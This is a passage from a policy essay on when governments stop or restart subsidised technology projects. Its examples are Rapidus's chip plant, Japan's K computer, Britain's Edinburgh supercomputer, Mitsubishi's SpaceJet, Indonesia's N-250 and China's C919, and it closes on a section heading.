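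The state has supplied nearly all of Rapidus's funding. It had approved ¥2.354 trillion of research and development aid by April 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan approves additional $4 bln for chipmaker Rapidus* (2026). It had also bought ¥250 billion of shares by June, out of a total of ¥424.95 billion raised from all shareholders, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). That leaves about ¥175 billion from private investors, so the government has committed nearly fifteen yen for every yen they have invested.

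Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus*, from August 2026, reports that the ministry wants to buy another ¥150 billion of shares and is considering ¥300 billion more in aid. Japan's three largest banks also plan to lend around ¥2 trillion, with the ministry guaranteeing about 80 per cent of it. If the banks lend the full amount and Rapidus then fails with nothing to recover, they will lose ¥0.4 trillion and the state will lose ¥1.6 trillion on the loans alone. Elpida's lenders had good reason to check whether it deserved another loan, but the guarantee leaves Rapidus's banks with much less reason to do so.

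Private shareholders are not much of a check either. More than 30 companies invested about ¥160 billion early in 2026, an average of around ¥5 billion each, which is a small sum for a firm like Toyota. Financial News (2026), a South Korean paper citing Japan's *Nikkei*, reports that ministry officials joined the negotiations and helped persuade them. Some had no direct need for advanced chips but felt they could not stay out of a national project. Their investment is better evidence of the ministry's influence over Japanese companies than of an expected profit.

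Ministers have meanwhile come close to announcing a soft budget constraint. When the industry ministry selected Rapidus for equity funding in November 2025, its minister, Ryosei Akazawa, called the project "a national endeavor that cannot afford to fail", as METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2025) translates it. (METI is the successor to MITI, which ran the Fifth Generation project.) The following April he promised to "spare no effort" in supporting it, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026). Such statements may reassure customers, who will not design a chip for a factory that could close, but they also reassure managers that the government will rescue the project if it struggles.

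Rapidus previously estimated that it would need roughly ¥5 trillion, but the business plan it submitted in November 2025 raised the figure to ¥7 trillion, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). We would expect a 40 per cent rise before production starts if the promoters were counting on refinancing, but such a rise is also fairly ordinary for a very large project, so it doesn't show whether Rapidus has a soft budget problem.

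The government has kept some control. An outside panel approved the 2026 aid, according to Digital Today's *Japan to inject about 6 trillion won into Rapidus*. The state also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto major decisions. It has supplied about 60 per cent of the share capital but limits itself to around 10 per cent of the votes, to leave private managers in charge. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus* reports that some of its other shares gain votes if the business deteriorates. Ministers would then take control just as they had to choose between rescuing the company and closing it. This arrangement is sensible if they are willing to close it, but otherwise it only gives them a bigger part in the rescue.

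### Late in 2026

Rapidus met its early deadlines. It started its pilot line in April 2025 and soon had working 2-nanometre transistors, the switches that make up a chip. It planned to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028 at 6,000 wafers a month, and to reach about 25,000 a month one year later.

In November 2026, news reports cited people familiar with the project who said that Rapidus still could not make usable SRAM, a fast memory built into the chip itself. Advanced processors contain hundreds of millions of SRAM cells. Rapidus had needed to produce SRAM reliably by the summer to stay on schedule, and these people thought it was at least several months late, according to 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Shilov (2026) observes in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that making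 single transistors is a much easier test. Rapidus replied that it was still working towards its target date and that its development results were confidential.

Three weeks later, on 3 December, Rapidus changed the target. It said it would start making some chips on schedule but would delay its high-performance chips for AI data centres until the year ending March 2029 or later. A spokesperson said potential customers kept raising their requirements because AI was advancing so fast, according to a Reuters report cited in 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026).

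This may be true, and it is the usual difficulty of aiming at a moving frontier, but it is probably not the whole explanation. *Nikkei*, as summarised in Chinese by 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), reported that Rapidus was also well behind in improving its memory cells and would need time to raise yields even after production began. It added that TSMC also starts with easier chips before making harder ones, so producing in stages is not in itself a sign of failure. But Rapidus had meant to offer both kinds at once and expected the AI chips to bring in the large orders.

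TSMC has been making 2-nanometre chips steadily for Apple since the summer of 2026, according to *Nikkei*. Rapidus's high-performance chips will therefore arrive nearly two years later at best. TSMC plans to start making the next generation, 1.4-nanometre chips, in 2028, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip startup Rapidus reportedly plans to build 1.4-nanometer fab* (2025). Even if Rapidus meets its new date, it could still be a full generation behind.

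Customers are the weakest part of the plan. James (2026) found in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* that Rapidus had about 60 potential customers in July 2026, but none had committed to buying in volume. Fujitsu is planning a server chip, and Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, said in 2025 that the company was talking to Apple, Google and other large American companies. Those talks don't commit anyone to buy, and even most of the airlines' reservations for Concorde never became purchases.

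### Paying for insurance

Koike mainly argues that customers need a second supplier. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, largely in Taiwan, and Reuters' *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips, Nikkei reports* quotes him as saying that tension between the United States and China has increased demand for an alternative. A war or blockade could cut Japan off from chips that its industries depend on. On this view, Rapidus is a kind of insurance, so it would not be a failure just because no war or blockade occurred.

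The argument is serious, and rough arithmetic shows what it requires. Suppose the government spends a net ¥3 trillion for fifteen years of protection, or ¥200 billion a year. If the chance of losing Taiwan's chips is 2 per cent in any year, the plant pays for itself if it would prevent at least ¥10 trillion of damage when that happens. This is about 1.5 per cent of Japan's annual output, and a long interruption could easily do more damage.

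To prevent much of the damage, a single plant would have to be working, with decent yields, before the crisis. It would also need spare parts for lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make. And Japanese firms would need designs ready for Rapidus's process, because a chip designed for TSMC cannot simply be moved to another factory. Without regular customers, those designs would not exist, so the plant's value as insurance depends more on commercial success than its defenders tend to admit.

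Japan can also protect its chip supply in other ways. It has promised TSMC up to about ¥1.2 trillion towards two factories in Kumamoto, in southern Japan. The first was in production by the end of 2024, making chips that are less advanced than Rapidus's but suitable for cars and cameras. A foreign owner might put other customers first in a crisis, which is a fair reason to want a Japanese company as well. But Rapidus should be compared with the protection the same trillions would buy in Kumamoto or in stockpiles, rather than with no protection at all.

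### What would count as failure

Nobody in the government has said publicly what result would make it stop supporting Rapidus. The target of "mass production" is too vague to serve as a test. Rapidus could make a few thousand wafers a month of its simpler chips in early 2028, at a loss and for companies the ministry had persuaded to order, and ministers could still announce that it had met its target on time.

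A better test would use the company's own plan. Rapidus expects to make about 25,000 wafers a month roughly a year after it starts production, and to go public around 2031. If by the spring of 2029 it is making only a small fraction of that and has no large customer that chose it without official persuasion, it will have missed its commercial goal. Supplying the armed forces or carmakers at that scale might still be worthwhile, but the government would have abandoned the project it approved, much as Britain and France did when they settled for sixteen Concordes.

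The insurance argument needs a separate test, such as whether the plant can make a specified list of chips essential to Japan at a stated yield. If ministers never write such a list, supporters can justify the plant on security grounds whenever sales disappoint, then return to the commercial case whenever somebody questions its security value.

The best time to set these tests is now, because most of the money is still uncommitted. The government's aid and all the share capital come to less than ¥2.8 trillion out of an expected ¥7 trillion. Concorde became hard to cancel after an even smaller share of its cost had been spent. No treaty protects Rapidus from cancellation, but other commitments are making it harder to cancel. The ministry's latest share purchase will help pay for research on 1.4-nanometre chips before the 2-nanometre ones work, and a national research institute is setting up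 a chip centre in Chitose because Rapidus is there.

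## Supercomputers: projects cancelled and then restored

A supercomputer consists of thousands of processors working together on one problem, such as forecasting the weather or simulating a new drug. Its owner scraps it after about seven years, because by then newer machines do the same work with much less electricity. A government that regrets buying one can therefore stop by not buying another, whereas a chip factory or an airliner programme continues until somebody decides to end it.

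Governments usually replace a supercomputer when it gets old. By then it has a building, a large power supply and researchers who have written programs for it, and planning for a replacement has to start years in advance. National pride adds to the pressure. The TOP500, published twice a year, ranks the world's fastest computers by how quickly they solve one huge set of equations, a test called Linpack. A country drops down the list whenever another country switches on a faster machine, even if its own still works perfectly. Governments are therefore committed to the next machine and a place in the rankings more than to any one computer.

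Governments have also cancelled supercomputers and then changed their minds. Japan did so within five weeks and Britain within a year.

### Why did Japan have to be first?

Japan's science ministry started the K computer project in 2006. The research institute RIKEN ran it, and Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi were to build the machine. Its target was 10 petaflops, or 10 quadrillion calculations a second, and its name comes from *kei*, the Japanese word for that number. Japan was trying to regain a lead it had lost. By late 2009, the three manufacturers had supplied only eight of the world's 500 fastest computers, compared with Hewlett-Packard's 212, according to *Japan's freeze on supercomputers marks end of era*, a Reuters report published by International Business Times.

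The original design combined two kinds of processor. Vector processors, NEC's speciality, apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, while scalar processors are closer to those in ordinary computers. techpartner.news' *NEC abandons Japanese supercomputer project* reported that NEC refused to enter the manufacturing phase in May 2009 because the cost would hurt its earnings. Hitachi, which had worked with NEC on the vector processor, also left. RIKEN dropped the vector processors and continued with Fujitsu.

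The government's science advisers then had to decide whether the state should stay in the project. Takashi Shiraishi argued that leaving because NEC had left would suggest that Japan had no firm policy on the technology, according to the advisers' published opinion on the 2010 budget. Another adviser warned that if the state stopped even once, the skilled people would disappear. An outside expert thought a scalar machine was the right choice but should have been cheaper. The ministry, however, was asking for ¥24.8 billion for the following year, up from ¥19 billion. The outside experts also wanted planning for the next computer to begin, though Fujitsu had yet to build this one.

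On 13 November 2009 the project came before the Government Revitalization Unit, which the newly elected Democratic Party had set up to find savings. Its panels questioned officials in public and then voted. One member asked, "Why does it have to be the world's fastest?" (reprinted in insideHPC's *Spending for Japanese Supercomputer Drastically Curtailed*, 2009). After about an hour the panel recommended giving the project almost nothing for the next year. According to Computerwoche's *Japan may put brakes on fastest supercomputer project*, the government had already spent more than ¥50 billion of an expected ¥115 billion.

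Four Nobel laureates called a press conference to protest. The science ministry received more than 150,000 e-mails within a month about the various cuts it faced, according to Physics Today's *Cuts to science budget moderated in Japan* (2010). The panel could only make recommendations, and Deputy Prime Minister Naoto Kan soon said on television that politicians would make the final decision. On 16 December, 33 days after the vote, ministers agreed to provide about ¥23 billion, according to HPCwire's *Japan Looks to Reinstate Supercomputer Funding* (2009). This was a fifth more than the project had received the year before.

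### What the review changed

The ministry still wanted to be first, but it made some concessions. It moved the 10-petaflop target from November 2011 to June 2012 and cut ¥11 billion it had meant to spend on getting there sooner, according to a January 2010 paper for the government's science council. It also promised to link K to university computers and pay more attention to users.

The delay did not last. In late 2010 the ministry proposed a supplementary budget with ¥18.6 billion to bring forward work planned for the following year (MEXT, *平成22年度補正予算(第1号)案の概要*). K topped the rankings in June 2011 and reached 10 petaflops that November, as originally planned. The project finally cost ¥111.1 billion, about ¥12 billion less than the ministry had expected before the review. The rushed and rather theatrical hearing seems to have saved around a tenth of the budget without delaying the main target,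 although researchers got access about three months later than first planned.

The American supercomputer Sequoia overtook K as the world's fastest in June 2012, three months before K opened to users.

### Did the users need this machine?

K was far more useful than the Fifth Generation machines. Eleven drug companies used it to predict how nearly 19 billion pairs of proteins and chemical compounds would bind, and a tyre maker used it to develop a rubber that saved fuel without losing grip. Research run on K won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, two years in a row, according to the science council's 2013 evaluation. More than 10,000 researchers used K in total, according to KCG (2021), a Japanese graduate school.

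In 2012, companies also applied for over four times as much computing time as was set aside for them on K, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. This evidence is weaker than it seems because much of the time was free, and companies may apply for free time that they would not pay for.

Users also did not necessarily need the fastest computer. When the government examined K again in November 2015, officials reported that only 15.2 per cent of its use involved more than 10,000 of its 82,944 nodes, each with one processor. The next largest computer in Japan was about an eighth of K's size, so it could have run most of the smaller jobs. The ministry replied that about 60 projects had used K's full capability, and that smaller machines could not have done the same work between them.

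Both sides had a point. A big computer that runs many small jobs at once isn't wasted if it does so about as cheaply as several small computers would. But in 2015 the ministry had few figures to settle this, and it still had no good answer to the question the panel had asked six years earlier, why Japan had to be first. It told the reviewers that it could not get useful cost comparisons from other countries. When Taro Kono, the minister for administrative reform, asked whether it had ever rejected any of the costs claimed for K, it could not answer on the spot. Kono complained that no project had been so poorly explained in years of such reviews, according to the official record of the session.

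Under the stopping rule, the 2009 decision looks more finely balanced than the protesters suggested. K still needed about ¥57 billion to build, and it then cost around ¥11 billion a year to run, so the remaining bill over its life was more than ¥120 billion. Almost half of the construction cost had been paid, but less than a third of the lifetime cost. Finishing it was probably still right, because the design was ready, the technical risk was modest, and cancelling would have broken up the only team in Japan building a computer on that scale. This is a judgement, however, because nobody has estimated what the research was worth.

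The lock-in is easier to see with K's successor, Fugaku. Researchers began preparing for it in 2010, two years before K opened, according to Fujitsu (2020). At the 2015 session, a reviewer who was otherwise hard on the ministry said that Japan could not let its achievements with K go to waste, so it would be efficient to build the next machine with the same company and the same type of processor. Engineers' experience has salvage value, and this was a reasonable way to use it. But the same argument can be made for every later machine, and it gets stronger each time.

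Fugaku's planned cost was ¥130 billion, of which the state would pay ¥110 billion. The physicist Kohei Itoh praised the plan for aiming at useful science instead of first place, and noted that Japan could design the processor but would have to get it made abroad. RIKEN switched K off in August 2019 and dismantled it to make room for Fugaku. Fugaku still took first place in the rankings in 2020, and researchers used it that year to simulate how droplets carrying the coronavirus spread indoors.

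### Edinburgh: shelved in 2024, restored in 2025

In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government chose the University of Edinburgh to host an £800 million exascale computer, which would make a billion billion calculations a second, 100 times K's target. It was due to start work in 2025. The university spent £31 million on a new wing to house it. On 2 August 2024, a month after taking office, the Labour government shelved the machine, along with a £500 million fund for AI computing.

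The science department blamed "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments" left by its predecessors, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation science's HS2 moment*. But an unnamed government source told the *Financial Times* that the computer was too focused on traditional scientific simulations and not enough on AI, a claim repeated in The Herald's *Edinburgh uni supercomputer made little strategic sense*. That explanation is hard to reconcile with cutting the AI fund on the same day. The real reason was probably the shortage of money, with the strategic argument added later as a justification.

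Peter Kyle, the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that November that the project "did not exist in the first place", because the Conservatives had never allocated any money to it. The Conservatives disputed this and pointed to their record research budget. *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* argued that Britain needed the machine, but agreed that it had never been clear where all the money would come from. Kyle was largely right about the accounts, but the university still had a £31 million building with nothing to put in it, and Data Center Dynamics reported that its vice-chancellor was lobbying politicians to restore the funding.

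In June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, promised up to £750 million for a national supercomputer at Edinburgh. Times Higher Education reported the government's claim that it would give scientists computing power "found in only a handful of other nations". That had been just as true ten months earlier. The main difference was that the government had now held its own spending review and could present the machine as its own choice. A year later the machine was part of a national strategy for AI computing, according to *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (Blackman, 2026), so the government had also dealt with the complaint about AI, at least on paper.

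The government has published no estimate of what the delay cost. Roughly, if a £750 million computer lasts seven years, it provides about £107 million worth of computing a year, so a ten-month delay loses about £90 million. But a later buyer gets better processors. If the performance a pound buys doubles every two years, waiting ten months makes the machine about a third faster. That would more than make up for the late start over the machine's remaining life, unless demand from AI companies pushed up chip prices in the meantime.

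Reversing the cancellation of a supercomputer does little damage, at least before much of it has been built, partly because the available hardware improves during the delay. A half-built airliner, by contrast, loses its engineers and its place in the market while ministers reconsider. But better hardware later doesn't help a scientist whose grant runs out in 2026, and the same reasoning would justify postponing the purchase forever.

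### Suprenum: the machine nobody brought back

West Germany tried to build its own supercomputer in the 1980s. Suprenum was a parallel machine designed for 5 billion calculations a second. In an article reprinted by JPRS (1989), an American government translation service, its founder, Ulrich Trottenberg, described it as a national project covering both hardware and software. Suprenum cost about $100 million, and the federal government paid more than half. The company set up to sell it hoped to find two or three buyers within the year at up to $16 million each, according to Tech Monitor. Three sales at the full price would have brought in $48 million, less than half the cost of development, before subtracting the cost of building the machines.

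The Suprenum supercomputer worked. While the government was hesitating over further support, the University of Erlangen installed a second set of processors, which passed its acceptance tests with 98.6 per cent availability. The government then let the project end, and Germany never built a second generation.

German scientists did not revolt as Japan's had, probably because they had other computers. German research centres had been using American Cray machines since 1980, and Siemens, which resold Fujitsu's supercomputers, raised its share of the German market from 14 per cent in 1986 to 43 per cent in 1992, according to *German Situation 1986-1992*. When Suprenum ended, Germany lost a supplier, but most researchers lost no computing time. Suprenum's designers had the most to lose, and there were few of them.

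Eventual use is a poor way to judge a supercomputer, because researchers adapt their work to the computer they are given. *Simulation for All* recounts how the University of Stuttgart bought the world's fastest computer in the 1980s and then spent years looking for users. K's 10,000 users show that it was useful, but not that Japan needed a machine of that size when it decided to build one.

### Lock-in or second thoughts?

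Exit costs cannot explain what happened in Edinburgh. Only about 4 per cent of the money had been spent, no treaty bound the government, and the £31 million wing was worth far less than the computer. Sunk costs may have mattered more in Japan, where the reversal was also much faster. But the Japanese finance ministry had to finish its budget by late December, so ministers had to decide quickly, whatever they thought of the money already spent.

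Neither government seems to have learned much about what its computer would be worth between cancelling the project and restoring it. Japanese ministers learned how angry the scientists were and got a slightly cheaper plan with more attention to users, while British ministers found the money. The reversals are therefore weak evidence that cancelling was a mistake. They are better evidence that both governments had cancelled too casually, Japan's after an hour's hearing and Britain's within a month of taking office.

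### Making a cancellation last

Other decisions made at about the same time lasted. The same Japanese review recommended no money for the GX rocket, according to the panel's voting record, and the government dropped its plans to launch it. Engineers continued developing the rocket's engine on nearly a third of the whole project's previous budget, which may have softened opposition to the cancellation. NEC's withdrawal from K also lasted. NEC would have had to invest its own money to return, and RIKEN no longer needed the company.

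The reason given for a cancellation also affects how long it lasts. A cancellation for lack of money loses its justification as soon as there is a new budget, and Britain's lasted ten months. An objection to the machine itself is harder to overcome. If the Japanese panel had found that four fifths of the likely work would run on computers an eighth of the size, the ministry would have had to answer that finding before asking for the money again.

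Above all, the users need an alternative. The Japanese panel proposed to take away a computer and offered its future users nothing in return, so researchers in every field had the same reason to object. If ministers had offered to spend half of the remaining ¥57 billion on smaller machines at several universities, some of those researchers would have gained from the cancellation. The Nobel laureates could still have argued that Japan ought to be first, but fewer people would have supported them.

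However, a cancellation should not always be permanent. A government that is unsure can keep the option of restarting a project by retaining its engineers, which Brazil failed to do with CEITEC. This is cheap when nobody has started building the computer, but it would have been much more expensive for the K computer, because Fujitsu was about to start manufacturing.

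## Passenger aircraft: outside tests and outside funders

Japan's ministers could restore the K computer within five weeks because they controlled the money and nobody outside the project had to approve the machine before scientists could use it. An airliner cannot carry paying passengers until aviation regulators have approved its design, and those regulators do not usually answer to the ministry sponsoring the aircraft. Some airliners also depend on a company or a lender that can refuse to pay. Such refusals ended projects in Japan and Indonesia while their governments still wanted the aircraft.

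### How an airliner gets its certificate

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft's design. The builder applies to the aviation authority in its own country, and the two agree on which safety rules the design must meet. American and European regulators normally apply the rules in force on the date of application, but for an airliner those rules stay fixed for only five years. A builder that takes longer may have to meet newer ones, so the safety standard, like the technological frontier, can change during the project.

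The builder and the regulator then agree on how to prove that the design meets each rule. Engineers can bend a wing on a rig until it breaks, or fly the aircraft through ice. Software is harder to check because nobody can test every situation that a flight-control system might meet. The builder therefore has to show that it developed the software properly, with records linking each requirement to the code and the tests. Those records are hard to produce afterwards, so an aircraft may fly well and still be years from approval.

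Next, the builder makes test aircraft that match the final design, and the regulator checks the evidence and joins the test flights. If the aircraft fails a test, the engineers change the design and repeat any work that the change affects. When everything passes, the regulator issues the certificate. The regulator also has to approve the factory and each aircraft that leaves it.

The certificate is valid only in the country that issued it. A foreign builder needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to sell to American airlines, and from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to sell to European ones. Both agencies accept some of the home regulator's work but also make their own checks. Without these approvals, a builder can sell little outside its own country. An aircraft builder has to wait for approval, whereas an AI developer can release a model despite a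 poor benchmark score.

According to METI's 2024 aircraft strategy, airliners took about five years from launch to certification in the 1980s and 1990s, and have taken eight or more since 2000.

### SpaceJet: always about four years away

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries launched its regional jet, later renamed SpaceJet, in March 2008. Japan had not developed a complete airliner for about half a century. The project grew out of government-subsidised research into a jet with 30 to 50 seats. The planners enlarged it to 70 to 90 seats because there was too little demand for the smaller size. Mitsubishi expected to deliver the first jet in 2013.

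Mitsubishi postponed the first delivery of its aircraft six times, much like the hypothetical project that is always £6 billion from completion. Mitsubishi Heavy's presentation to a METI committee in June 2023 lists the dates and the reasons. In April 2012, the first delivery was nearly four years away, after Mitsubishi had stopped production because it had no agreed plan for proving that the aircraft met the rules. In August 2013, it was again nearly four years away, after delays with equipment, software and test plans. In January 2017, it was three and a half years away, because engineers had to move electronic equipment and redesign the wiring to meet the latest safety standards.

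The aircraft first flew in November 2015, and the test fleet logged more than 3,900 hours. Mitsubishi's engineers could build a jet, but they had little experience of certifying one. Their last comparable work was on a business jet around 1980, and the company hired foreign experts too late. Mitsubishi also admitted that lax internal reviews had forced it to change the design after production began, and that it had put near-term milestones such as the first flight ahead of the programme as a whole. Japan's aviation regulator received the application for certification in October 2007 and did not begin its own test flights until March 2019.

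Mitsubishi paused development in October 2020, when the pandemic had left airlines with few passengers. The South China Morning Post reports that the company cut 95 per cent of the remaining staff. Mitsubishi cancelled the project in February 2023. The total cost was about ¥1 trillion, according to a Kyodo report carried by Nordot. METI's strategy puts government support for the underlying technology at about ¥50 billion, a twentieth of that sum, though the state also paid for a new certification centre.

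Certification was about 70 per cent complete when Mitsubishi gave up. Finishing it would have cost around ¥100 billion a year for several more years. If we take "several" to mean three, the remaining cost would have been ¥300 billion. The project had more than 400 orders at its peak, so Mitsubishi would have had to earn about ¥750 million above production cost on each aircraft just to cover the rest of the certification work.

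It would probably not have sold that many. American airlines have agreements with their pilots' unions, called scope clauses, that limit the size of the jets their regional partners may fly. Mitsubishi had designed a 90-seat aircraft hoping the unions would accept a higher limit, but they did not. Mitsubishi would therefore have needed a lighter model for its main market, which would have taken several more years.

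Certification was only one of the reasons SpaceJet ended. Even a certified aircraft would have been too big for many American customers, and the regional market had shrunk. But the need for certification made the project's failure hard to disguise. The company had promised aircraft on particular dates, and without a certificate it could not deliver a simpler version and announce success, as Rapidus could by delivering a few thousand wafers.

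The regulator could only withhold the certificate, so Mitsubishi had to decide whether to keep paying. According to METI's strategy, the project finally ended because a private investor could not expect to recover its money. A ministry paying the whole bill could have carried on despite the same bad news. Even with private money at stake, Mitsubishi spent twelve years on the aircraft before pausing. But it eventually stopped even though most of the certification work was done, unlike the students, nearly all of whom wanted to finish the radar-proof plane.

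Stopping also let Mitsubishi move SpaceJet engineers to Japan's next fighter aircraft. The company kept a business supporting the CRJ, an older regional jet, and so stayed in contact with airlines and foreign regulators.

### The N-250 and the IMF

The N-250, a propeller airliner built by the Indonesian state company IPTN, first flew in August 1995. The company's head, B. J. Habibie, was also the research minister and a close ally of President Suharto. The aircraft still had no type certificate when the Asian financial crisis struck in 1997 and Indonesia had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

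In January 1998, Indonesia agreed to stop supporting IPTN's aircraft, effective immediately. The IMF's statement covered money inside and outside the official budget, as well as special access to credit. Ending only the budget funding would have achieved little, because governments can pay through other channels.

Suharto responded that IPTN would in future rely on "private funding". The aviation magazine FlightGlobal thought, with good reason, that this was unlikely to stop indirect state help. IPTN was already calling its next aircraft, a $2 billion regional jet, a "non-government" project. But Suharto chaired the company raising the money, which had sold some of its shares to state investors and pension schemes.

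Suharto fell from power in May 1998, and Habibie became president. The IMF's June 1998 list of Indonesia's commitments marks the end of support for IPTN's projects as done. Although Habibie had built the N-250, he did not restore its funding, presumably because Indonesia needed the IMF's next payment. The aircraft never received its certificate.

The Indonesian case is stronger evidence of an outside funder's power than SpaceJet, because the project's greatest supporter was president and still could not save it. But it doesn't show whether the aircraft was worth building. The IMF was trying to rescue Indonesia's finances and would have cut off a promising airliner just as readily, whereas Mitsubishi had at least weighed its own jet's costs and customers. Governments also rarely need the IMF badly enough to let it choose which projects to stop.

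### China's C919 and its captive buyers

China has removed most of these outside checks at home. COMAC, a state-owned company, builds the C919 to compete with the Airbus A320neo and the Boeing 737 MAX. China's regulator certified the plane in 2022. Its biggest customers are state airlines, which are captive buyers, meaning the project's sponsor can direct them to buy. Concorde, too, ended up flying only for its sponsors' state airlines.

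By the end of September 2026, COMAC had delivered 43 C919s, according to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026). China Eastern, China Southern and Air China had 42 of them. In early December, COMAC announced another 210 orders at the Zhuhai air show. *Comac erhält Großaufträge für C919* (2026) reports that one leasing company, SPDB, ordered 100, and that Air China and Sichuan Airlines ordered 20 each.

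Captive buyers can help a catch-up project by keeping the factory busy while the manufacturer gains experience, and by giving a new airliner the years of service it needs before cautious airlines will trust it. But their orders are weak evidence that the aircraft is good. How much they fly it is better evidence, because an airline can buy an aircraft to please the government and then leave it on the ground. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites industry figures of 3.2 flights a day for each C919, compared with 3.7 for an A320. That is respectable for a new type, although state airlines may feel some pressure to fly it as well as buy it.

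Production is much further behind. COMAC took almost four years to deliver 43 C919s, while Airbus was building about 45 A320-family jets every month in 2023. At COMAC's average rate so far, the orders from Zhuhai alone would take nearly nineteen years to fill. COMAC intends to build faster, but it cannot without foreign help.

The C919 depends on engines from CFM International, a joint venture between America's GE and France's Safran, and on Western avionics, the electronics used to fly and navigate. The American government can therefore restrict the project's supply of essential parts, and no Chinese regulator or airline can prevent it from doing so. In 2026 the US Commerce Department began limiting the number of aircraft parts it licenses for COMAC, according to ch-aviation's *US caps aircraft parts exports to COMAC*. The aviation consultancy CAPA reports in *What's behind COMAC's slowing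 pace of deliveries in 2026?* that COMAC's deliveries of all its aircraft fell by 35 per cent that year as engines and avionics became harder to get.

COMAC cannot overcome an export limit by building a better aircraft, so the limit is not a test of the aircraft. The company can only find other suppliers, and a new engine would need extensive certification of its own. CAPA points out that Chinese parts would give Beijing more control but could make foreign airlines less confident in the aircraft. For now, the C919 also gives China little protection against a US cutoff, since a complete American embargo would stop its production too.

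Outside China, the C919 still has to pass the usual regulatory tests. In July 2026, European pilots had almost finished their test flights and had found no major hardware risks, according to sources quoted in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026), but nobody could say when EASA might approve the aircraft. The oldest C919s had just begun their first heavy maintenance checks, which should give foreign inspectors evidence of how well the aircraft last, according to *China’s first C919s get critical ‘C-checks’ as European regulators watch* (Chen, 2026).

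NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) relays a claim that Airbus deliveries in China were running late because Europe had been slow to approve the C919. If that is true, China was using its airlines' purchases to press a safety regulator to approve the aircraft faster, and a large enough customer can threaten the independence of an outside test. EASA, the European regulator, had not visibly given way.

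Few other countries could copy China. Japan's two main airlines had ordered only 57 of the 400 or more SpaceJets, so they could not have supported the project even if they had bought as the government directed. In its strategy, METI considers building an airliner mainly for domestic use, without American or European approval, but rejects the idea because the Japanese market is too small.

### The YS-11: certified and still a failure

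Japan had already built an airliner, the YS-11 propeller aircraft, that regulators in Japan and the United States certified in the mid-1960s. Its manufacturer, 60 per cent state-owned, produced 182 between 1964 and 1973. The project ended with a deficit of ¥36 billion, according to Asia Business Daily's *'10 trillion won poured in'... Japan's Mitsubishi announces suspension after 15 years*. That is nearly ¥200 million per aircraft. METI's 2023 review of the industry attributes the end of the YS-11 largely to commercial problems.

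Certification could not have prevented the YS-11's losses, because regulators check whether an aircraft is safe, and the YS-11 cost more to build than it could sell for. The certificate arguably made the losses bigger by allowing the company to keep selling. To catch the problem, the government would have needed a commercial test, such as whether airlines free to choose would pay more for the aircraft than it cost to make. It would also have needed an owner who cared about the result. The state held a majority stake in the YS-11's manufacturer, whereas SpaceJet's losses fell mostly on Mitsubishi.

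Japan abandoned the goal of building its own airliner and gained a substantial business supplying Boeing instead. Its manufacturers made 15 per cent of the airframe of the 767, 21 per cent of the 777 and 35 per cent of the 787. By 2019 the country's aircraft industry had annual sales of about ¥2 trillion, including military work. METI worries that relying on Boeing leaves Japanese firms waiting for it to decide what to build, which is a reasonable concern but a much smaller problem than another ¥1 trillion loss.

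### Japan tries again

Thirteen months after Mitsubishi cancelled SpaceJet, the Japanese government announced plans for another airliner. It would be ready after 2035 and might use hydrogen or hybrid-electric engines (Hiyama and Osaki, 2024, *Japan unveils next-generation passenger plane project*). FlightGlobal put the planned investment at about ¥5 trillion. Even if companies supplied half, the public share would be fifty times what the government spent on SpaceJet's technology.

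METI had studied the failure carefully. It blamed inexperience with certification, inexperience in managing foreign suppliers, the American market, and the way the government had supported the project. The new plan addresses the first two problems quite well. Mitsubishi had tried to learn how to design, certify and sell an airliner all at once. Under the new plan, Japanese firms would work with established foreign manufacturers, join their projects at the design stage, and test new technologies in flight before committing to an aircraft. METI also wants to use stage gates to narrow the choice of engine technology.

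METI's answer to the fourth problem is more worrying. It concluded that one private company could no longer carry the risk of an airliner and that the state should take on more of it. The first conclusion may well be right, since Mitsubishi told the ministry that a new aircraft and its engines could require trillions of yen and take 20 to 40 years to pay back. But if the state takes over most of the risk, it also removes the investor who stopped SpaceJet.

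At the March 2024 committee meeting on the strategy, one member said the government should signal clearly that it would follow the roadmap for its roughly 25 years, because talented engineers might otherwise hesitate to commit their careers to the industry, according to the ministry's minutes. This is a real difficulty, and ministers have used similar language to reassure Rapidus's customers. But a stage gate is useful only if people believe the government might stop, and by promising to continue for 25 years the government would be telling them that it won't.

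Mitsubishi's head of commercial aviation told shareholders in 2024 that it was too early to decide whether to return to building complete aircraft, according to Air Data News. METI should take that caution seriously, since no other Japanese company knows as much about what the last attempt cost.

The new plan therefore avoids SpaceJet's mistake of going it alone, but the state could again carry most of the loss, as it did with the YS-11. The plan is still at an early stage. By September 2025 the government's technology agency, NEDO, was evaluating a one-year study meant to turn the roadmap into detailed projects. In June 2026 Japan was seeking an alliance with Boeing (Ryall, 2026, *Japan seeks Boeing alliance to rival China in aviation race*). If Boeing invests a lot of its own money and remains free to leave, it could act as a check on the project, as Mitsubishi did last time. If Japan covers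 Boeing's costs to secure its help, Boeing will have little reason to object to a bad aircraft.

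## What ended the failures and what the successes had in common

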